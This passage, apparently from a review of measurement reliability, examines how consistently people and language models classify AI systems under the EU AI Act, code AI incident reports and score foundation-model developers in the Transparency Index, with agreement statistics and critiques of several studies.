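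Some cases were unclear because of the draft's wording. It listed systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behavior" as high-risk, so appliedAI couldn't rule out that class for a chatbot from the food brand Maggi that suggested recipes based on a customer's preferences. That reading is strained, since the clause concerns the management of workers. Other cases were unclear because information was missing. A tool that finds security weaknesses in computer networks could be high-risk for a customer that runs critical infrastructure and low-risk for any other.

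The raters sometimes filled such gaps with assumptions. They classed a tool for detecting cyberattacks as high-risk because they assumed that its user, the Energy Saving Trust, generates or distributes electricity. The description says only that the Trust works on energy efficiency and clean energy. They classed a similar tool at a commodities trader as unclear. Another entry combines a bank's system for recognising callers by voice with an unrelated product, a website's search engine. The stated system is the search engine, but appliedAI classed it as high-risk because "it identifies individuals by their voice".

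appliedAI acknowledges that some cases were unclear for lack of detail and that more information might reduce the share. It doesn't say how many, so the 40 percent can't be divided between vague law and thin descriptions. The figure may also be on the high side. When appliedAI discussed the cases with EU institutions, it learned that most of the unclear ones could fall into the lower class. Nor does the study measure reliability, because it reports no separate second rating. Whether different people would agree is one of the questions it puts to the institutions.

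Lima and colleagues left systems whose risk class was unclear out of their survey of laypeople. This made the experiment cleaner, but a regulator has to classify those systems too.

### One system, two classes

A system's risk class can depend on a single fact that isn't public. One of appliedAI's cases is Eagle Eye, a tool that Deloitte developed to warn a large financial firm when its debtors might become insolvent, using patterns learned from information on the internet. The public description mostly refers to companies, but appliedAI classed the tool as high-risk on the condition that the debtors include private individuals.

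The table shows how the final Act applies to this tool in two cases that differ only in that fact. Both cases assume that the firm uses the tool in the EU.

| Step | All debtors are companies | Some debtors are private individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In scope | In scope |
| Definition | AI system, because it learns patterns from data | The same |
| Prohibited practices | None | None, unless it scores people on unrelated behaviour |
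| Product law | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Listed uses | None, because Annex III covers only individuals' creditworthiness | Assessing individuals' creditworthiness |
| Exceptions | Not needed | Not available, because the tool profiles people |
| Transparency | No duty, because it only sends alerts to staff | The same |
| **Class** | **Minimal-risk** | **High-risk** |

Only someone who has seen the firm's loan book can tell which column is right. Two careful outsiders could assume that the debtors are companies, agree on "minimal-risk" and both be wrong. If the firm later started using the tool on individuals, even Deloitte might not know, and the firm would take on the provider's legal duties because it had changed the tool's purpose.

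### An experiment with a decision tree

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, tested whether a decision tree of 20 questions helps people classify systems under a draft of the Act. Their 16 participants all worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each participant classified four short descriptions of systems using extracts from the draft, then another four using the tree. Eight people classified each description with the tree and eight without it.

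Four of the eight cases were "obvious", meaning the draft itself covered them, and four were "non-obvious" cases from the literature. The researchers measured accuracy only for the obvious cases, since the others had no agreed answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.667 is the usual minimum.

| Measure | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
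| Alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, non-obvious cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks. Participants made 32 classifications of obvious cases in each condition, so the percentages correspond to 21 and 23 correct answers. Everyone used the tree second, so practice could explain a difference of two. A breakdown by risk class in Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the master's thesis behind the study, shows where the answers changed:

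| Obvious case | Expected class | Correct without the tree, out of 8 | Correct with the tree, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal | 5 | 6 |
| Chatbot | Limited | 4 | 7 |
| Recognising patients' emotions | High | 4 | 3 |
| Biometric identification of protesters | Prohibited | 8 | 7 |

The improvement came from the two lower classes. On the only high-risk case, most people who used the tree gave an answer that counted as wrong, but the answer key for this case is doubtful. Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the key changes that the adopted Act made to Annex III, so a reader of the earlier draft may have had good reason to choose another class.

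For the non-obvious cases, the tree reduced agreement almost to chance level. Its first question asks for a broad value judgement: whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. In one case, social robots recorded the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment. Without the tree, most participants called this high-risk. With it, those who answered "yes" to the first question tended to reach "prohibited" and those who answered "no" tended to reach "limited", so one early disagreement led to a large difference in the final class. One participant thought that all AI systems pose significant risks to people, and classed even automatic speech transcription as prohibited.

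Legal training helped only a little. Among participants with a legal background, the tree raised accuracy on the obvious cases from 10 to 11 correct answers out of 14, while agreement (alpha) fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Such small numbers don't prove much, but they illustrate that accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions.

Some participants said that the descriptions had forced them to make assumptions. They wanted to know the system's purpose, its output, the data it used and who was responsible for it. Such details matter for one non-obvious case, software that assesses the risk of reoffending. The final Act bans some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, but allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Readers can't tell from a one-line description which kind of system the software is.

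*Tough Decisions?*, a conference paper by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, reports the same 16 participants and the same figures. The thesis and the two papers therefore report a single experiment.

### Practitioners who classify their own systems

People inside a company should find it easier to classify their own system, since they know what it does and who uses it. Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used a web-based questionnaire to apply the final Act. Eleven did so while researchers watched, each assessing a real system from their own work, and the other 67 worked alone.

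Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about product law. To answer it, they had to know whether any of 20 EU laws covered their product and whether that law required an independent assessment. The Act's definition of "safety component" also differs from the one in some of those laws, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules could misapply the term without noticing.

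People with inside knowledge can therefore struggle to classify a system. An engineer may know every technical detail of a train's camera system and still not know which approval procedure the law requires. Some participants also misread the questions on prohibited practices and considered possible misuse of their system instead of its intended use. Outsiders face the same legal difficulties and know less about the system.

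The study measured difficulty, confidence and use of the help features, but gives no figure for accuracy or agreement. The researchers saw several misclassifications but don't report how many, and they had no second person classify each system separately. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy or agreement, because someone who misunderstands a legal term may still feel sure of the answer. Even so, only half of the ten people in the observed group who answered the follow-up survey agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help.

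The participants used definitions and worked examples most. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems, and the Commission's draft guidelines now provide some examples. No one in these studies had access to those examples, so agreement might be better today.

### A language model on invented scenarios

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can assign AI systems to the Act's four risk classes. One language model wrote 339 short scenarios from the text of the Act, each meant to fit one class. A second model, the mid-sized Mistral Small 3.2, was then given each scenario with relevant articles of the Act and classified it.

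Recall is the share of scenarios in a risk class that the model assigned to that class, and precision is the share of the model's assignments to that class that were correct. The F1 score combines the two into a single number, where 1 is perfect.

| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
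| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the top two classes but recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. The published figures imply that it labelled around half of them, or more, as limited. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act's unclear definitions of the two lower classes. Their own definitions probably contributed. They based the limited class partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, and described it as covering systems in or near critical domains. Under the Act, the transparency duties depend on simpler facts, such as whether the system interacts with people.

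The high-risk score doesn't show that a model could classify real systems equally well. The model that wrote the scenarios knew the intended class of each one beforehand, so the text tends to reveal it. One prohibited scenario describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A company with such a product would be unlikely to advertise it in those words. Each scenario also states the intended use, the input data and the domain, facts that appliedAI's raters and the participants in the decision-tree experiment often lacked.

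The answer key is also uncertain, because it records the class that the first model was prompted to illustrate. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios. They mention a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which could count as either high-risk or prohibited. The high-risk scenarios also drew mainly on Annex III, so the benchmark does little to test the product-law question that practitioners found difficult.

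The benchmark contains a far higher share of prohibited systems than a regulator would normally see. They make up 21 percent of the scenarios, whereas appliedAI found one possible case among 106 systems. If one system in 100 were prohibited and the model kept the same error rates, about four in five of its "prohibited" labels would be wrong.

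## Coding incident reports by hand and by language model

People who code incidents don't have to predict what a product might do, because the events have already happened, but they depend on what a reporter found out and chose to print. A coder typically reads a news story and records what kind of harm occurred, what caused it and sometimes how severe it was. Researchers then count the codes to see which harms are common and whether they are increasing.

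### How a story becomes an entry

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), and volunteers supply its material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they come across, and only some search for cases systematically. An editor then decides whether each submission describes an incident, which the AIID defines as an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system.

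The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on software. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories.

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218. The gap is partly due to how the two projects count incidents. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a month later can become a new incident. It also includes general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, only three separate cases remained, so counting entries instead of cases would give a total more than 25 times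 as high.

Human editors face hard decisions too, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe several from their own work on the AIID in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component came into use or when the harm ended. An editor could also record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. Reports of crashes involving self-driving cars often contain too little technical detail to distinguish one accident from another. Harm to society as a whole, such as when a recommendation algorithm amplifies misinformation, may have no identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

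They regard uncertainty as unavoidable because most of their evidence comes from third parties who don't know everything about the system. Two taxonomies on the AIID platform handle it differently.

The first is the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from the Georgetown centre that ran Aiken's survey. Hoffman and Frase, who designed it, argue that intangible harms are inherently hard to assess and that separate projects can measure harm inconsistently. Their taxonomy replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. The coder records whether the harm is tangible or intangible, its category (for example, physical health, financial loss or human rights), and whether it has occurred or only might. By 2024, coders had applied the taxonomy to 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

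The second, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, is about causes. The coder records what the system was for, which technical methods it used and what went wrong, and marks each answer as known or likely. If a news story reports only that a self-driving car braked suddenly on a motorway, the coder can enter a perception error as a likely cause. Two coders can still disagree about whether a guess is good enough to count as likely.

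### Three events and their codes

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Each incident received one code for harm to the individual, one for harm to society and one for the main cause, which they call the failure mode. They explain their choices in three cases:

| Reported event | Code for individual harm | Code they ruled out or left to the cause field | Main cause |
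|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates | Dignity and representation | Psychological | Malicious use |
| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona | Physical and health | Psychological | Overreliance or misleading human-like design |
| A detector at a Baltimore-area school mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student | Autonomy | Physical and health | Unreliable system |

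Each of these choices depends on coding rules as well as the news story. The coders put the chatbot case under physical harm because they code harm by its outcome and record the psychological path to it in the cause field. A coder without that rule could reasonably choose "psychological".

The rule is hard to follow even for Jiao and colleagues, who wrote it. Elsewhere in the study, they list the same Character.AI death as a representative case of psychological harm. They also give Alexa's suggestion that a child touch a live electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but a toy telling a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm.

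The cause field also needs a rule, because each incident gets only one cause. In the school case, the detector made a mistake, and no one at the school checked the alert before armed police responded. Jiao and colleagues, whose rule is to code the cause closest to the harm, chose the detector's error. An investigator who wanted to prevent a repeat might care more about the missing check.

### How often human coders agree

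To measure reliability, Jiao and colleagues drew 150 of their incidents at random, and two coders labelled them before discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes/no "worst-case" flag, which marks incidents where the report doesn't confirm that the harm fully occurred.

Both alphas are below 0.80, the level Krippendorff requires for firm conclusions, and the alpha for failure modes barely reaches the usual minimum. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about causes as provisional.

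Some of those findings are more reliable than others. The coders had most trouble separating violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Norm violations (398 incidents) and regulatory breaches (227) together make up 47 percent of the collection, but because coders had trouble separating them, it is unsafe to conclude that one is more common than the other. Both belong to the broader family of human, organisational and deployment failures, so confusing them doesn't change that family's total of 779, compared with 196 for failures of the model itself. The two types of misuse also share a family. If these were the coders' main confusions, the finding that most reported harm to children involves deployment rather than a model defect would still hold.

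*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) tested a taxonomy for security incidents, in which an attacker typically exploits a weakness in an AI system. The taxonomy describes the incident and the weakness separately, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. In the tests, different coders consistently identified similar topics, a looser standard than choosing identical labels.

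The highest agreement figure in this literature, a kappa of 1.00, deserves the least weight. It comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which sorted 50 AI system failures into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety and compliance failures. An outside engineer then classified 20 of them without seeing Bajaj's labels and chose the same class for all 20.

Two raters could match on all 20 cases partly by luck. If the true rate of agreement were 83 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79, they would still do so about once in 40 attempts. The engineer was also not a complete outsider to the work, having written an earlier paper that Bajaj cites and builds on. The descriptions may also have been easier to classify than raw news stories. A keyword program that Bajaj had tuned on the same 50 descriptions reproduced 49 of the labels, which suggests that the wording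 of the descriptions often reveals the class.

The test covered only the failure class. Bajaj alone assigned all the other labels, including whether a failure was "silent", meaning no alarm revealed it. The study's main empirical finding is that 19 of 36 public incidents were silent. If a second rater relabeled two of those 19 as not silent, silent failures would be a minority.

### Language models compared with people

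Mengesha and colleagues built a tool that searches an incident database for cases relevant to a precise question, such as how many incidents involve injuries from self-driving vehicles. For each entry, a language model labels the subject match and the harmful event match separately as true, false or indeterminate. An entry counts as a full match only if both labels are true.

To test the tool, three people rated a sample of entries on vehicle injuries and four rated a sample on chatbots. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and it rated each set once. The table shows mean kappas between pairs of raters:

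| Topic | Decision | Person and person | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle injuries | Subject matches | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicle injuries | Event matches | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicle injuries | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject matches | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Event matches | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people about full matches more closely than they agreed with each other, but it did worse on three of the four component decisions, and much worse on vehicle events. One likely reason is that the model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree about the component but agree that the entry isn't a full match. Such disagreements don't lower the full-match score or change the count of matches, but they would matter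 to someone who wanted to know why an entry didn't qualify.

The mean of 0.81 also includes one person whose answers matched the model's perfectly. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels. Without that perfect match, the mean would be about 0.75, still above the 0.68 between people. Because there were so few raters, they describe the comparison as a sanity check, not as proof that the model is as good as a person.

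In a larger comparison, Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to assign up to five of 32 response labels to each incident. Two annotators labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's choices or each other's.

| Pair | Labels both used | Labels either used | Pooled Jaccard index | Records with identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 931 | 1,417 | 0.66 | 27% |
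| Model and annotator 1 | 941 | 1,242 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Model and annotator 2 | 1,059 | 1,306 | 0.81 | 55% |

Judging from the totals, annotator 2 assigned 1,265 labels, annotator 1 assigned 1,083 and the model assigned 1,100. Some of the disagreement between the two annotators therefore came from how readily each added another label rather than from different views of what happened in the incident.

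Agreement also varied widely between categories. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", kappa was only 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1. The press seldom reports internal governance measures of this kind, so the figures may rest on very few records. The category's name is also vague, and Popchanovska and colleagues gave the annotators and the model only the category names, without definitions, to make the comparison fair.

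As a result, the study measures whether people and a model interpret the names in the same way, not whether they would follow the written rules. For example, the definition of "Denial & Defensive-Based Actions" excludes a company that disputes technical details while fixing the problem, but a rater who sees only the name can't know that.

### Why a model can agree with everyone

Suppose two people answer 100 yes/no questions and agree on 80. A model gives the shared answer on those 80 and answers the other 20 at random. Each random answer matches one of the two people, so the model matches each of them on about 10 of the 20. It therefore agrees with each person on about 90 questions, although they agree with each other on only 80.

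A model can therefore score higher than the agreement between people by avoiding unusual answers on the easy cases, even if it has no skill on the hard ones. So agreement between people isn't a ceiling on a model's score, although Mengesha and colleagues describe it as one.

Popchanovska and colleagues' totals fit this pattern closely. The two annotators disagreed on 486 labels. The model differed from annotator 1 on 301 labels and from annotator 2 on 247, a total of 548. Each disputed label counts once in that total, because the model must match one annotator and differ from the other. The remaining 62 come from labels on which the annotators agreed and the model differed from both. Each of these counts twice, so there were only 31 in the whole sample. On the disputed labels, the model matched annotator 2 on 270 (56 percent) and annotator 1 on 216 (44 percent).

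The model's high scores therefore come almost entirely from labels that the two people agreed on. The study has no third source that could show how accurate the model was on the disputed labels.

Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model's labels are good enough for analysing thousands of records together. A single model interprets the categories in much the same way for every record, while a large team of people would interpret them in many different ways. But if the model misinterprets a category, the error pushes every count in the same direction and doesn't average out.

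### Errors that raters share

In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, the two annotators and the model worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles, not from the articles themselves. If the extraction left something out, none of them could label it, and their agreement would be unaffected. In a separate check, another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 87 percent of 375 extracted statements faithful to the article.

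Some of the final labels in their case studies are plainly wrong. One entry concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The model coding the reports recorded that someone had restricted the system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool. In another case, the owner of the technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after readers found mistakes, but the model recorded no restriction.

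Using several models guards against error only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three fail on the same cases, the vote is still right only 80 percent of the time, even though the models agree on every case. Models can easily make the same mistakes when they read the same text, follow the same instructions and apply the same unclear category.

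Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested such a vote in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP is a security community that publishes a ranking of the main risks in software built on language models. Three models from different developers (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) sorted 6,639 incident records into 20 risk categories. A human reviewer then checked a sample to estimate the share of correct labels in each category.

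The labels were correct 93 percent of the time for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. They were correct only 13 percent of the time for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical indexes that some AI applications search, even though three models had voted. The models tended to confuse this category with the poisoning of training data, a related but separate problem.

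Some categories overlap so much that a vote among models can't settle which label is right. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, but it is also a deliberate abuse of AI and possibly a way around a content filter. Lambros and Wilson report that human reviewers also found these cases hard to separate. When the models give such a video the same label, their agreement may only reflect a shared bias toward that label.

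The accuracy figures also have weaknesses. The reviewer first judged each record without seeing the models' votes but saw them before making a final decision, which could have biased the answer key towards the models' labels. All 323 direct checks of the labels' accuracy used records from software vulnerability databases and none used the 342 records from a collection of news-based incidents, so the vote's accuracy on news stories is unknown. Lambros and Wilson also give conflicting accounts of irrelevant incidents. They report in one passage that the models' consensus placed 2,394 records outside all 20 categories, but in another that their classifier never used that option, although about 38 percent of the reviewed records belonged there.

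In a further comparison, on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had selected and labelled, the classification reproduced only 26 percent of that group's labels. Bieringer and colleagues had similarly poor results when they tried ChatGPT on their security taxonomy, and call automated tagging "of limited use".

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the coding tasks differed. Mengesha and colleagues asked a model whether an entry fitted a narrow description, and Popchanovska and colleagues gave their model short statements and fairly familiar labels. The security taxonomies require finer technical distinctions, often from text that doesn't contain the necessary facts. A model's good score on one coding task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

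### Severity ratings in the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Incident counts give a rude chatbot and a fatal crash equal weight, so users of incident data also want to know how severe the harm was. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of 44 people who work on AI risk said that better methods of estimating severity were "greatly needed".

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds such ratings to incidents from the AIID. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the version of 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater infers from the report, which makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all.

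For example, if a chatbot leaks customers' bank details, the loss of privacy is a direct harm and a later theft from an account is an indirect one. Even if the article doesn't mention any theft, a rater might infer some financial harm, and two raters who agree on every stated fact could easily infer different amounts.

Giudici and colleagues warn that severity information in incident collections is often noisy and that annotators may disagree because the reports are incomplete. They therefore use only the order of the severity levels and don't assume equal steps between them. They measure how unevenly severity is spread across incidents, and by their indices it is most uneven for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm. This pattern doesn't validate the ratings, since a second rater might have produced a different one.

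A proper validation would need independent raters and a separate result for each of the ten kinds of harm. Most incidents probably involve only a few kinds, so matching low ratings for the rest would inflate any overall agreement figure.

Results from other projects give little reason to expect such a test to go well. Kappa was 0.58 for Jiao and colleagues' simple worst-case flag and only 0.09 when the Farsight raters judged the severity of imagined harms. Mengesha and colleagues also had raters record severity but calculated kappa only for the matching decisions.

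The number of people harmed is also hard to establish. Mengesha and colleagues' tool found 12 AIID entries from 2025 about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that they involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about a review of harmful chatbot personas. Different estimates for those two would change the total more than all the other coding decisions combined.

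The tracker records the rater's confidence and notes on missing information, so users can set aside the ratings with the weakest basis and see whether their conclusions still hold.

### What never reaches the coder

Before anyone can code an incident, it has to pass through six stages, which Mengesha and colleagues compare to a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm and attribute it to an AI system. A record has to exist and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than two in 100 would end up in the database.

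The incidents that get recorded are also unrepresentative. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, because each person loses a little and nobody notices the pattern. Jiao and colleagues expect their collection to miss slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Every account in it comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company rather than from a child.

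The gap is large for chatbots and self-harm, for example. Mengesha and colleagues use figures published by OpenAI to estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it could be far off. It also counts conversations, while a database counts publicised events. Even so, a database with 12 matching entries can't show even roughly how common such conversations are.

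The number of incidents can't show whether the systems are becoming safer either. By the same estimates, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60 to 33 percent. Someone who saw only the rising number of incidents would wrongly conclude that the risk per conversation had increased.

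Reports are even less informative about causes. A reporter can establish that a detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, but usually can't tell whether the cause was poor training data, a badly chosen alarm threshold or a faulty camera. Jiao and colleagues therefore say only that a harm and a failure mode occur together in reports, not that one caused the other.

Some types of failure may be missing from public reports altogether. Bajaj found no sufficiently documented public case for one of the six classes, operational failures such as missing emergency procedures. The class instead contains six composite cases based on anonymised company failures. We can infer little from the lack of public cases about how often such failures happen, because outsiders rarely see a company's procedures.

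New reporting laws may not fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the authorities to publish or combine the reports. Laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most extreme events, and they don't require public disclosure either. Regulators may therefore soon have better incident data than the researchers who code news reports.

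## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: double scoring and company replies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The scores are based on what the companies publish about themselves, whereas incident coders work from news reports. Companies can reply before their scores become final. The three editions date from October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In each, two researchers scored every item separately, so the index provides several thousand double-scored judgements about AI companies.

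### What a point means

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes/no indicators, worth one point each. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model. "Model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and "downstream" indicators cover how people access and use it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) awards points for publishing information, whatever that information shows. To earn the point for one indicator, a developer had to test its model for risks before release and publish the results at release. IBM's answer listed results for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, on a scale where higher is better. The indicator sets no pass mark, so much worse results would have earned the same point. Only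 four of the 13 companies earned it.

Likewise, a low total doesn't by itself mean that a model is dangerous. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. That shows how much more IBM had published about Granite 3.3 than xAI had about Grok 3, but not which model could do more harm. (The AI Safety Index, whose expert panel grades companies' safety practices, comes closer to that question.)

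Since 2025, a company can also earn a point without disclosing the information, if it states that it doesn't have it and names the party that does, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

### One indicator from evidence to score

The indicator on computing hardware measures whether a developer discloses the type and amount of the main hardware used to build its model. In 2023, Meta scored 0 on it for Llama 2. In its 2024 report on the same model, Meta disclosed both, listing 16,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. The scorers had different evidence in the two years about the same hardware.

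For Llama 4, which the researchers scored in 2025, Meta wrote that training had taken 7.38 million hours of processor time on H100 chips. This identifies the type of chip but not the number of chips, since about 10,000 running for a month or 20,000 running for half a month would use that many hours. A scorer would enter 0 if they took "amount" to mean the number of chips, but 1 if they accepted total hours.

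After the scorers settle any such difference, Meta sees the draft and can reply, for instance by stating the number of chips. In the final results, Wan and colleagues treat the disclosure as incomplete and give Meta no point for it.

### How often the scorers agreed

The table shows the results for each edition. The 2024 figures come from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024).

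| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Double-scored items | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Disagreements | 148 | 206 | 138 |
| Percent agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | about 0.70 (estimate) | about 0.77 (estimate) |
| Average final score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

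Only the 2023 edition reports a kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that it implies:

Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.55

This figure is consistent with the scores. If each scorer awarded a point on 34 percent of items, close to that year's average draft score of about 36, chance agreement would be 0.34² + 0.66², or 0.55.

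The estimates for the later editions use the same reasoning and assume that both scorers awarded points equally often, at a rate close to the average score. For 2023, this method gives 0.68, compared with the published 0.67.

Percent agreement is lower if we exclude the items on which neither scorer awarded a point. In 2023, at least one scorer awarded a point on roughly 430 of the 1,000 items, and both did on about two-thirds of those. In 2025, both did on roughly three-quarters of the items where at least one had.

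### What the format does to these figures

Scorers agree more easily on yes/no questions, as they do on any scale with few categories. Bommasani and colleagues chose the format partly for this reason, since a narrow criterion leaves less room for subjective judgement. They also usually gave the full point when a disclosure seemed to deserve half, which helps two scorers reach the same answer but hides how many of their shared answers were close calls.

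The format can also exaggerate disagreement. Two scorers who both find a disclosure borderline will disagree completely if one rounds up and the other rounds down. On a scale from 0 to 3, they might have been one step apart.

The two researchers resolve every disagreement by discussion before the scores are published, so the agreement rates describe only their draft scores. To measure how reliable the published scores are, a second pair of researchers would have to repeat the whole exercise and reach their own joint decisions. None of the three editions reports such a test.

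The scorers also belonged to the team that wrote the indicators, so they shared an understanding of the wording that outsiders might lack. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that later editions might use outside scorers to make the results easier to reproduce, but the 2025 scorers were still team members.

Disagreement between scorers matters most for companies with similar totals. In 2025, the scorers disagreed about 11 times per company. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would typically have moved a company's total by one or two points. That could reverse the order of Google (41) and Amazon (39), but not of IBM (95) and Writer (72). If one scorer were consistently more generous, the shift could be larger.

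### Researchers' searches and companies' reports

The first two editions are useful to compare because the method changed while the indicators and the standard for awarding a point stayed the same. In 2023, researchers searched for public evidence. In 2024, companies submitted reports that addressed each indicator directly.

Bommasani and colleagues expected the reports to make scoring less subjective, since researchers would no longer have to decide whether a loosely related passage answered the question. Overlooked documents, one of the two main causes of disagreement in 2023, should also have become rarer. Yet percent agreement barely changed. Most disagreements may always have been about how to interpret an indicator, or the reports may have removed some disagreements but created others because they contained many more statements to judge. The set of companies also changed, so we can't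 tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

In 2025, agreement rose by four percentage points, too much to put down to chance if the scores are independent of each other. But Wan and colleagues had rewritten the index, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many of the new definitions were stricter and more specific, and for the first time companies received an example of a good answer to each question. Some cases were also very easy to score, since Midjourney and Mistral got zero on all 34 upstream indicators and two scorers with no evidence in front of them will rarely disagree. Wan and colleagues give one agreement rate for all 13 companies, so whether agreement depended on who wrote the report remains unknown.

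Who wrote a company's report had a much clearer effect on its score. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. For 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. A company can disclose its internal organisation chart, for example, which an outsider is unlikely to find.

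Part of the gap is probably because secretive companies are less willing to take part. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights or terms of use. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that the chance to disclose more explains a good part of the difference, though six indicators are too few to estimate how much with any precision.

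### Evidence that both scorers miss

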